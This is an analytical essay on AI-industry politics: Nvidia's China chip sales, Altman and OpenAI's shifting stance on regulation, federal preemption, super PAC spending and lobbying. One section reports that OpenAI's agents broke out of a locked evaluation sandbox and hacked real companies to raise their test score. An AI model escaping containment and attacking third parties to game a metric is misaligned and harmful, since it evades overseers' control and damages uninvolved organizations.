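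Nvidia may have feared that Chinese customers would stop planning around a supplier whose deliveries depended on American demand, and would move to Huawei permanently. Huang makes this argument about CUDA. Nvidia may also have wanted more bargaining power with its giant American cloud customers. Selling to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would make it less dependent on those customers, while the GAIN AI Act would have made it more dependent. Finally, it may have expected officials to use the certificates as an excuse to refuse licenses. All three reasons are commercial, although the first is also part of Huang's case about the national interest.

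Nvidia said that licensed H200 sales would not affect its supplies to American customers. But it reported "certain supply constraints" in its filing for the quarter to July 2026, so the problem the bill was meant to fix was real. The H200 was by then an older product, and American buyers mostly wanted newer ones, which reduced the overlap between Chinese and American demand. But the old and new chips still compete for some of the same manufacturing capacity and memory.

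Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington on December 3, 2025, and told reporters that the bill would harm the country even more than the diffusion rule. Congressional negotiators left the measure out of the final defense bill, which was released days later, and Trump announced the H200 decision the day after its release. Within a week, Nvidia had prevailed over its largest customers in the fight over the bill and won a concession from the president. The following November, it gave up the sales that the concession allowed.

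That reversal came within a week of Huang's resignation, and either the change of leadership or a change in Nvidia's commercial interest could explain it. The company's shareholders and products were the same, but its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke differently from Huang, telling investors that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board also set up a committee to oversee export controls and national security. However, Nvidia also had less to gain from the sales by then. Beijing was blocking most of the chips, Nvidia was paying a 25% tariff on those that got through, and the trade brought in 2% of its revenue while attracting a great deal of political trouble. A chief executive might have ended the sales for these reasons alone, whatever their personal convictions.

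### AMD, the equipment makers and two more bills

The other sellers broadly took Nvidia's side, though less loudly. When the April 2025 license requirement also covered the MI308, AMD's weakened chip for China, AMD warned of a charge of up to $800 million. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that she understood the security concerns, but that if the world couldn't get American chips it would turn to others. AMD accepted the 15% revenue share. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for American chip companies, asked the government in July 2023 to hold off on further restrictions until it had studied their effects, and complained that the diffusion rule was "rushed out the door". These arguments suited the chip sellers' commercial interests and didn't depend on a view about superintelligence.

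Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in response to the H200 decision. The bill would treat advanced chips somewhat like weapons, giving Congress time to review a sale to China and vote to block it. His committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026, over the public objections of the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks. Chip makers have a strong interest in keeping such decisions with the president, since Huang could persuade one man more easily than a nearly unanimous committee. The bill appeals to American developers for the same reason as any other limit on Chinese compute, but it does not give them the priority in buying chips that GAIN AI offered.

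The largest American makers of chip-making equipment, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, got around 40% of their revenue from China in 2024, about twice Nvidia's share. When the first controls came out in 2022, Applied Materials and Lam each expected to lose $2 billion or more in sales over the following year. The equipment makers also had a grievance that Nvidia did not, which was that the controls sent business to their direct competitors. ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan could sometimes sell or service machines in China that American companies could not. In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association complained to the Commerce Department about this and asked it to get allies to adopt similar limits.

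The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, would do roughly that. It would press allied countries to match American limits on chip-making equipment, and let Washington extend its own rules to their companies if they refused. The bill would help American equipment makers by binding their foreign competitors, a version of raising rivals' costs, but stricter limits would also shrink the Chinese market for everyone. A company that had already lost most of its advanced sales to China would have little left to lose and might welcome the bill. One that still sold a lot of older equipment there would rather keep the existing rules, even though they restrict its foreign competitors less.

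## OpenAI's changing position on regulation, 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman called for AI regulation before he co-founded OpenAI, and was still discussing it eleven years later as the company's chief executive. During that time, OpenAI grew from a small nonprofit into a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year. If leaders' positions on regulation follow their companies' interests, Altman's position should have changed as OpenAI's interests did.

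| Date | What Altman or OpenAI said | What they did in private or through lobbying | The company's situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Governments should regulate superhuman AI | Altman proposed an AI lab to Elon Musk and promised to support regulation | Not yet founded; began in December as a nonprofit |
| 2022 | Little about new laws | Told EU officials that GPT-3 was not "high risk" | For-profit arm with capped returns under the nonprofit; ChatGPT not released until November |
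| May 2023 | The US should consider licensing the most capable models | Was still meeting EU officials about their AI law | Same legal form; clear lead with GPT-4; billions from Microsoft |
| August 2024 | Frontier rules are a federal matter | Lobbied against SB 1047 | Same legal form; shrinking lead; about to raise $6.6 billion |
| March 2025 | Federal oversight should be voluntary and should replace state laws | Put this to the White House in a formal submission | Trying to restructure; new competition from DeepSeek; raising up to $40 billion |
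| May 2025 | Government approval before release would be "disastrous" | Was working with the White House on data centers | Nonprofit to keep control; small lead over China; $500 billion building project |
| July 2026 | AI development may need pacing | Discussed pacing with White House officials and helped word a petition | Public benefit corporation; strong competition from Anthropic; burning cash |
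| September 2026 | No share sale in 2026, because of safety | Told staff that it might slow its most advanced work | Same legal form; needs still more money for compute |

### Altman's posts of 2015

Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, when he published two blog posts about superhuman AI in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called such AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought that even an AI that wasn't evil might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, much as we wash bacteria off our hands without wishing them ill.

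In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman wanted the US government to create a new agency and other governments to pass similar rules. Regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training such a system. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, though not how they worked. Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, get a person's approval for each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of their code. Altman doubted these safeguards would stop anything except accidents, but thought they were worth trying.

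He also wrote that governments often over-regulate technology, and that these rules should slow innovation as little as possible. He wasn't worried about losing the race to another country, because American companies had a "huge head start". He thanked several people, especially Dario Amodei, for reading drafts.

This is good evidence that Altman feared superintelligence before he had an AI company to promote. His private statements from that year are consistent with this. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he proposed starting a lab so that someone other than Google would build advanced AI first. He added that they would "aggressively support all regulation". His second post called for governments to fund research by groups that followed the rules, which could have helped him because he co-founded such a group nine months later.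 But OpenAI relied on donations at first, so this looks like a coincidence.

### Washington and Brussels in 2023

On May 16, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government consider requiring a license or registration to develop or release any model above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). Developers would test such models before release, have outsiders test them, and publish the results. He also wanted an agency that could revoke licenses. According to SecurityWeek, he said the agency should block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", that is, copy themselves and escape their developer's control.

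Altman said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*. Start-ups would have needed a license only once they could train models of similar scale, by which time OpenAI would presumably already have one.

OpenAI was then the clear leader, and a leading developer gains from licensing if it is confident of getting a license. This motive was weaker at OpenAI than at an ordinary company because a nonprofit controlled the business and investors' returns were capped. Altman also told the senators that he owned no shares. He could still have wanted OpenAI to win, so his request for licensing fits both a belief in the danger and a wish to protect the company's lead.

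OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is a better test, because the European Union was much closer to passing a law. The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission documents to show what OpenAI asked for. In June 2022, three employees told officials in Brussels that they worried the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways.

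In the paper, OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It asked for exemptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions. OpenAI got much of what it wanted in the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, which left out the amendment and gave general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had sent the paper at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

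Most of this lobbying is compatible with what Altman told the Senate. GPT-3 was a weak model by 2023 standards, and someone could sincerely want light rules for it and licenses for much more powerful systems. Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever took roughly that position in *Governance of superintelligence*. They wanted an international authority to inspect the most powerful systems, but no "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models below a significant threshold. They also suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much capabilities grew each year, an idea Altman returned to in 2026.

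Critics noticed that the threshold was convenient for OpenAI. The blog Jabberwocking estimated that superintelligence was the better part of 20 years away and called the plan "pie in the sky". On that estimate, the rules OpenAI was volunteering for would not affect any of its products for a long time.

The testimony is harder to reconcile with what Altman said in London later that month. He had many criticisms of the AI Act and said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, though he soon withdrew the threat. By then OpenAI was selling GPT-4, the most capable model available, so he could no longer say that the rules were about a weak one. The licensing he requested would burden OpenAI only if Congress acted, while the European law was likely to pass, and OpenAI tried to make it less strict.

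### The White House submission and the testimony of 2025

When OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, it argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. In February 2025, the Trump administration requested proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's March 13 submission, signed by its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked for no binding safety rules. It proposed that companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" to keep it informed about risks and new capabilities. Participating companies would get threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts and protection from state laws on frontier-model security.

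OpenAI cited SB 1047 in its submission as an example of such a law, although Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier. It also complained of 781 AI bills in the states that year. Preemption was a common request. Google asked the administration to override a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier models, TechTarget reported. Anthropic's response to the same call for proposals focused on tighter export controls and on building the government's ability to test models. OpenAI's request was therefore closer to that of Google, its largest competitor, than to that of Anthropic, whose leaders talked most about danger.

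OpenAI's stated reason was China. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January, and OpenAI wrote that America's lead was "not wide" and was narrowing. This was a reasonable basis for changing its mind, because Altman's 2015 argument relied on a huge American head start. If that head start was gone, regulation could do more harm than he had assumed. But OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 five months before R1 appeared, so R1's release can't have started the change.

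OpenAI's position on export controls also changed that year. In March, the company wanted to keep the three tiers of the Biden administration's diffusion rule and move many countries into the top tier, but by August Altman doubted that export controls worked at all.

On May 8, 2025, Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". According to the transcript by Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman's reply became his best-known remark: "I think that would be disastrous." The question was leading, and he went on to talk mostly about training data, chips and infrastructure rather than safety tests. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good but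 had become more afraid that it would go too far.

Altman was still the least enthusiastic witness on the panel. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to set standards for AI. Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave all said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." On this question, Su was more open to a government role than Altman was.

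Altman did reverse his position, even if Cruz's wording exaggerated the change. Two years earlier he had suggested requiring a license to release a model, which is a form of prior approval. In 2023 he had also distinguished the few most powerful models from the rest, but he didn't tell Cruz that approval made sense for the first group and would be disastrous for the second.

Altman's own forecasts make the change more surprising. In 2015 he thought superhuman AI was probably decades away. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told the senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence, before Trump's term ends in January 2029. So he asked for less regulation as the technology he had warned about came closer. By then OpenAI also needed far more money and government help than it had in 2015. In January 2025 he had joined Trump to announce Stargate,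 a $500 billion plan to build data centers, which needed permits, electricity and investors.

### The breach of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked real companies during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to raise their test score. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

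Altman then said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for each new level of capability. He also told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing. OpenAI had helped to word "Pacing the Frontier", a petition in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international system for slowing development.

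The breach was close to the accident Altman had imagined in 2015, when he suggested requiring developers to use computers with no network connection. If OpenAI had run the evaluation on such machines, the agents could hardly have reached Hugging Face. The view of the danger he already held in 2015 is enough to explain his alarm.

The pause in training is the best sign that Altman meant what he said, because the burden fell only on OpenAI. We have only his account, though, and a company that has just lost control of its agents has practical reasons to stop and find out why. Calling for everyone to slow down is easier for OpenAI than pausing, and might even help it, since people may blame OpenAI less if they see the breach as a problem for the whole industry.

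### The postponed share sale

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026. On September 11, Altman told Fortune that the IPO would not happen that year because, "[g]iven everything happening with safety," it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He first wanted to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate. He also argued that OpenAI needed to be free to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders.

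This makes some sense, because new shareholders would have bought OpenAI's stock expecting fast growth and might have sued or sold if the company then chose to slow down. Altman also told employees that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, which matched his public statements, though a chief executive in his position must expect such remarks to leak.

But there was an earlier, commercial explanation for the delay. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, cites a June 25 New York Times report that OpenAI was leaning toward waiting. A major consideration was the sale of shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, which had raised $85 billion and reached a value of $1.8 trillion before its shares fell sharply. Renewed fighting in the Iran war had also unsettled the markets. The report appeared almost four weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach,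 so the breach can't have first led the company to consider a delay, though it may have led the company to decide on one.

OpenAI's finances could have been another reason, since going public would have meant disclosing its losses in detail. However, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualized revenue had grown 20% between June and July.

Anthropic's share sale makes the safety explanation less convincing. Amodei was at least as alarmed as Altman and called for a slowdown the day after Altman's interview, yet his company went public in November. If safety fears made it a bad time to sell shares, they should have stopped Anthropic too. The companies differed more in their finances than in their leaders' fears, since Anthropic was making an operating profit and OpenAI was burning billions.

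Waiting had a cost for OpenAI, which had to keep finding private investors to cover its losses while Anthropic's sale brought in a great deal of new money. The higher the price investors would have paid in 2026, the more Altman gave up. If the price would have been poor, he gave up little, and safety was a respectable reason to give for a choice he would have made anyway.

### Opportunism, new evidence or a stable view

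Many observers of the 2025 hearing concluded that Altman was an opportunist. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was trying to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". The Democrats who ran the Senate in 2023 wanted to hear about safety, but by 2025 Republicans ran it and wanted to hear about beating China. OpenAI also had competitors close behind it by then, and licensing suits a company much better when it is far ahead.

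Opportunism is a poor explanation for Altman's 2015 posts, because he had no AI company then and few politicians cared about the subject. It also fits his behavior in September 2026 poorly. Hong reports that President Trump rejected calls for more AI regulation that month and said that existing civil and criminal law was enough. Altman still endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace and kept talking about pauses, which he would not have done if he had only been following the people in power. He may have been following public opinion or his own employees by then, but if the explanation lets him follow anyone who happens to agree with him, no evidence could disprove it.

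New evidence would easily explain Altman's remarks in July 2026, since OpenAI's agents had just attacked two companies. DeepSeek's success also explains some of what he said about China in 2025. But new evidence can't explain why he turned against binding rules between 2023 and 2025, while he was becoming more confident that AGI was near. Experience may have reassured him, since hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without a catastrophe, but ChatGPT's record is little reason to worry less about the much more powerful models for which he had wanted licenses.

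The kindest interpretation is that Altman always held the same view and stressed different parts of it as politics changed. He has long wanted strict rules for the most powerful systems and light ones for everything else, preferably set by national governments and coordinated internationally. His 2015 warning about over-regulation, the 2023 capability threshold and most of the European lobbying fit this view. His interest in pacing also goes back at least to the May 2023 post.

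The two entries from 2025 are the hardest to explain if OpenAI's view was stable. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws on frontier-model security as well as from rules on ordinary products. Altman had wanted the strictest rules on frontier-model security, but OpenAI now offered a voluntary scheme in place of the state laws. Two months later he rejected prior approval without making an exception for the most powerful models.

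The record makes most sense if Altman's belief in the danger stayed fairly steady while his support for binding rules depended on how much they would burden OpenAI and who was in power. He supported licensing when it was a suggestion to Congress, but objected to laws in Europe and California when they were close to passing. Like his request for licensing, his 2026 remarks on pacing did not oblige OpenAI to do anything until others acted.

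### Brockman and the employees

OpenAI's leaders and staff don't all agree, so Altman's statements don't always reflect the views of others at the company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, signed the May 2023 post that proposed an international authority and a yearly limit on the growth of AI capabilities. He later became a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state AI laws. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. In November 2025, Leading the Future said it would campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI expressed support for that law a month later.

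Some employees want to go further than Altman. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the pacing petition, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on slowing the race together. Alex Zhao, a research scientist there, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks. Brockman and these employees probably all own OpenAI shares, so their financial interests are roughly similar. Brockman donates his own money, not OpenAI's, and his donations fit the company's March 2025 submission to the White House much better than what Altman was saying by July 2026.

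## State laws, federal preemption and campaign money

Brockman's donations to Leading the Future funded one side of a dispute over whether the federal government or the states should write the rules for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all asked Congress for a national standard, but they can mean very different things by it.

### Why companies want one federal rule

Companies usually complain about a patchwork of fifty different laws. For a large developer, the extra paperwork is the smaller part of the problem. Suppose complying with California's law costs $5 million a year, the figure assumed earlier for SB 1047, and each of the other 49 states has a similar law that adds $500,000 for its own forms and deadlines. A developer would then pay $29.5 million a year, about 0.04% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

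Developers have more reason to worry that the strictest state will set the rule for the whole country, which federal preemption would prevent. Car makers once built separate versions of their cars for California, but a developer trains one frontier model at enormous cost, and few developers would give up selling it in California. If Illinois required every model to pass a test before release, developers would have to run the test even if no other state required it.

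It does so only if the federal rule is a ceiling, which bars states from regulating the same subject more strictly. A floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. The table shows how each kind of firm would fare if only money and competitive position mattered.

| Firm | Weak federal ceiling | Strong federal ceiling | Strong federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Gains | Mixed: heavy duties it can afford, but only one set | Loses: heavy duties, and states can add more |
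| Trailing developer | Gains | Loses: the same duties, spread over less revenue | Loses more |
| Open-weight developer | Gains | Loses heavily if it must answer for modified copies | Loses most |
| Chip maker | Gains a little, through its customers | Loses if the rule slows training | Loses slightly more |

All four gain from a weak federal rule that states cannot exceed, so we can learn little about leaders' beliefs from a company's request for one. A company whose leaders fear superintelligence should refuse to give up state laws until it sees a strong federal rule.

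### From the moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting any federal rule in their place. Budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but only if their provisions affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

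Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times that June, calling it too blunt for such a fast-changing technology and asking for a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic would have gained from the moratorium like every other developer, so his opposition fits what the table would lead us to expect from someone with goals beyond a light regulatory burden.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they knew they had lost, so the margin was larger than the actual opposition. But many Republican governors and state attorneys general had also opposed the moratorium.

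Supporters failed again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. The order also put some of those states' broadband funding at risk. An executive order can't void a state law, though, and New York went on to adopt the RAISE Act and Illinois adopted SB 315.

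The next proposals in Congress offered something in return for overriding state laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, included independent audits, incident reports and stricter duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors wanted uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

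The politics changed over the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory government safety standards. They wanted a strong federal minimum that states could add to. The signers included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that has little in common with most of the others.

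### The super PACs and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had opposed SB 1047, gave $25 million each. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 and then another $25 million. The network has one arm for each party. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them.

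It copied this approach from Fairshake, a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, explains that the method is to build a huge fund, spend it against a few candidates who favor regulation, and support friendly candidates in both parties. The fund can influence even legislators it never attacks, because they know it exists.

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, started a rival network, Public First, a few months later. It wants stronger safeguards than Leading the Future does. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July. Sledge reports that Anthropic doesn't allow its money to be spent on elections, and that Amodei gave $1 million of his own. Anthropic's condition has limited effect because a nonprofit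 that receives millions for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

These gifts are weak evidence of belief because they were small relative to Anthropic's revenue. At its third-quarter pace, the company takes in $20 million in less than three hours. The gifts carried a political risk, since they financed opponents of the White House's policy on state laws when Anthropic depended on the government for permission to sell its models. On the other side, the Brockmans' $50 million was far more than OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

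Meta set up its own political committees and concentrated on state elections, which most counts of AI money in the midterms leave out. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports candidates of both parties through separate arms, and $20 million into a California-only committee. As an open-weight developer, Meta gains from weak AI laws in any state. State legislators also often want to regulate its social media business, so its giving can't be attributed to AI alone.

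Nvidia and Huang don't appear among the main donors to any of these committees. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz as donors. Stan and Sledge don't list Nvidia or Huang as donors either. Both could still have given money, because political nonprofits can keep their donors secret.

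But if they did stay out, their interests would easily explain it. Export controls matter more to Nvidia than state laws do, and the president mostly decides export controls. Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Huang could see the president in person, which is the kind of access many donors give money to get.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future picked Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in the 12th District, which covers the middle of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the June 2026 primary would effectively decide the seat.

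The advertisements against Bores were mostly about immigration. He had once worked for Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software the immigration agency ICE uses, and the ads accused him of profiting from that work. He said he had left because of it. The choice of subject was cynical, since Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's backers. It also suggests that the group didn't expect Manhattan Democrats to turn against a candidate for regulating AI. Fairshake's ads had likewise rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. The ads supporting Bores presented him as the legislator who had stood up to the AI companies.

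Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's count. Sledge analyzed federal records and found a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. On either count, more AI money supported Bores than opposed him, but he finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who had once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and had his endorsement.

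Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but its ads may not have caused his defeat. Lasher had strong local support, and Bores's allies outspent his attackers by $15 million to $8 million. The result also did little for the group's policy goals, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. If the group wanted to frighten other legislators, Public First's spending undercut that aim by showing that politicians who write AI laws may get more money spent defending them than attacking them.

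Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. He had a reason to find something good in his defeat, but Leading the Future's behavior after the primary supports his claim.

### The November 2026 elections

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then became much more cautious. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, though Bot Mutiny reports that the network had $34 million in cash. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the industry had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and feared for their jobs.

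Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans supported by either AI network lost in the closest races, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

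Those measures threaten Nvidia's sales more directly than the RAISE Act does, because Nvidia can't sell chips for a data center that is canceled. But federal preemption of state AI laws might not protect Nvidia from them. Trump's December order told officials to leave data-center infrastructure mostly out of the national framework they were drafting, so towns could keep refusing permits.

Groups that spend heavily on safe seats can report high win rates. Fairshake's spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%, but White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, so its wins there are equally poor evidence of its influence.

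The losses should be read with similar caution. The day after the election, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races with a result in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of them. These PACs had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones, but most of the money came from crypto. AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 seats in the whole cycle, including primaries.

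Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Republicans it had backed lost too. Democrats had a very good year, and a national swing of that size would have beaten many Republicans regardless of who paid for their ads. To credit the AI money with a win or a loss, we would need to know how the candidate would have done without it, and 68 races in one unusual year are too few to show that. The results support only the modest conclusion that the money couldn't make light regulation popular. Altman seems to have concluded this before the election, since he said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His remark was awkward because his company's president had done much to fill one such fund.

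### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbying is cheaper than campaigning and less exposed to voters. PowerMap (2026) gives 2024 lobbying totals for OpenAI and Anthropic that are consistent with the combined $2.71 million for those two and Cohere, a smaller developer, reported in TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). For 2025, Meta's total comes from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, Nvidia's and OpenAI's from Raw Story, and Anthropic's from *OpenAI Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms* (2026).

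| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.3 million | $7.1 million in the first quarter alone |
| Nvidia | About $0.6 million | Nearly $5 million | About $2.6 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | Just under $3 million | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | $0.7 million | $3.1 million | More than $3.5 million |

In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent nearly twice as much as the other three combined. Anthropic spent more than four times as much that quarter as it had a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Spending kept rising in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Its totals run higher than the figures in the table, so the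 two sets of figures don't form a single series. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million.

Nvidia's lobbying spending followed disputes over its chip sales more closely than the debate over superintelligence. The company spent $1.6 million in the first half of 2025, according to Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* (2025), which leaves more than $3 million for the second half. During those later months, Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act and Huang was pressing for permission to sell the H200. Nvidia's spending fell in the first half of 2026, after he had won on both. A company worried mainly about safety laws would have had more reason to lobby in 2026, when Congress began to draft them.

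We can't infer much about the other companies' motives from their lobbying totals, because filings list subjects and bills but don't have to include which side a company took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing for the second quarter of 2026 covered military procurement and AI in health care, and that OpenAI's covered copyright and cloud computing. Some of Anthropic's increase was probably self-defense, since in June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that took its newest models offline, and the company had to negotiate to get them back.

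For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. They asked what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were pursuing them, and how. Agenda-setting, which means steering policymakers toward some questions and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, the capture of academic research, for instance by funding it, in 10, and the control of information in nine. The social status of people in the industry and the industry's influence on the media each came up in seven.

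The experts mainly worried that companies would get weak regulation or none, or rules that favored some goals at the expense of others. The numbers count how often a subject came up in 17 conversations, so they don't measure how much influence any of these methods had. Still, the conversations suggest that lobbying totals miss much of companies' influence. For example, a company can set the agenda by publishing a safety framework that legislators then copy, and this won't appear in any lobbying filing. The study also predates the AI super PACs and most of the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying.

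In *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen searched House lobbying disclosures from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. It found 1,332 lobbyists working on these subjects in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. When each lobbyist is counted once per client, corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the activity in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 such lobbyists, Microsoft 63, Meta 55 and AMD 43. Nvidia had 28, the same number as the American Hospital Association.

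That last comparison shows how broad the measure is. The study counts a lobbyist who raised AI once during a year of work on hospital budgets the same as one who spent the year fighting a safety bill. Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but the count can't establish this, because Congress had passed no major AI law before the surge either, and some of the lobbyists were asking for one.

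### The three bills of late 2026

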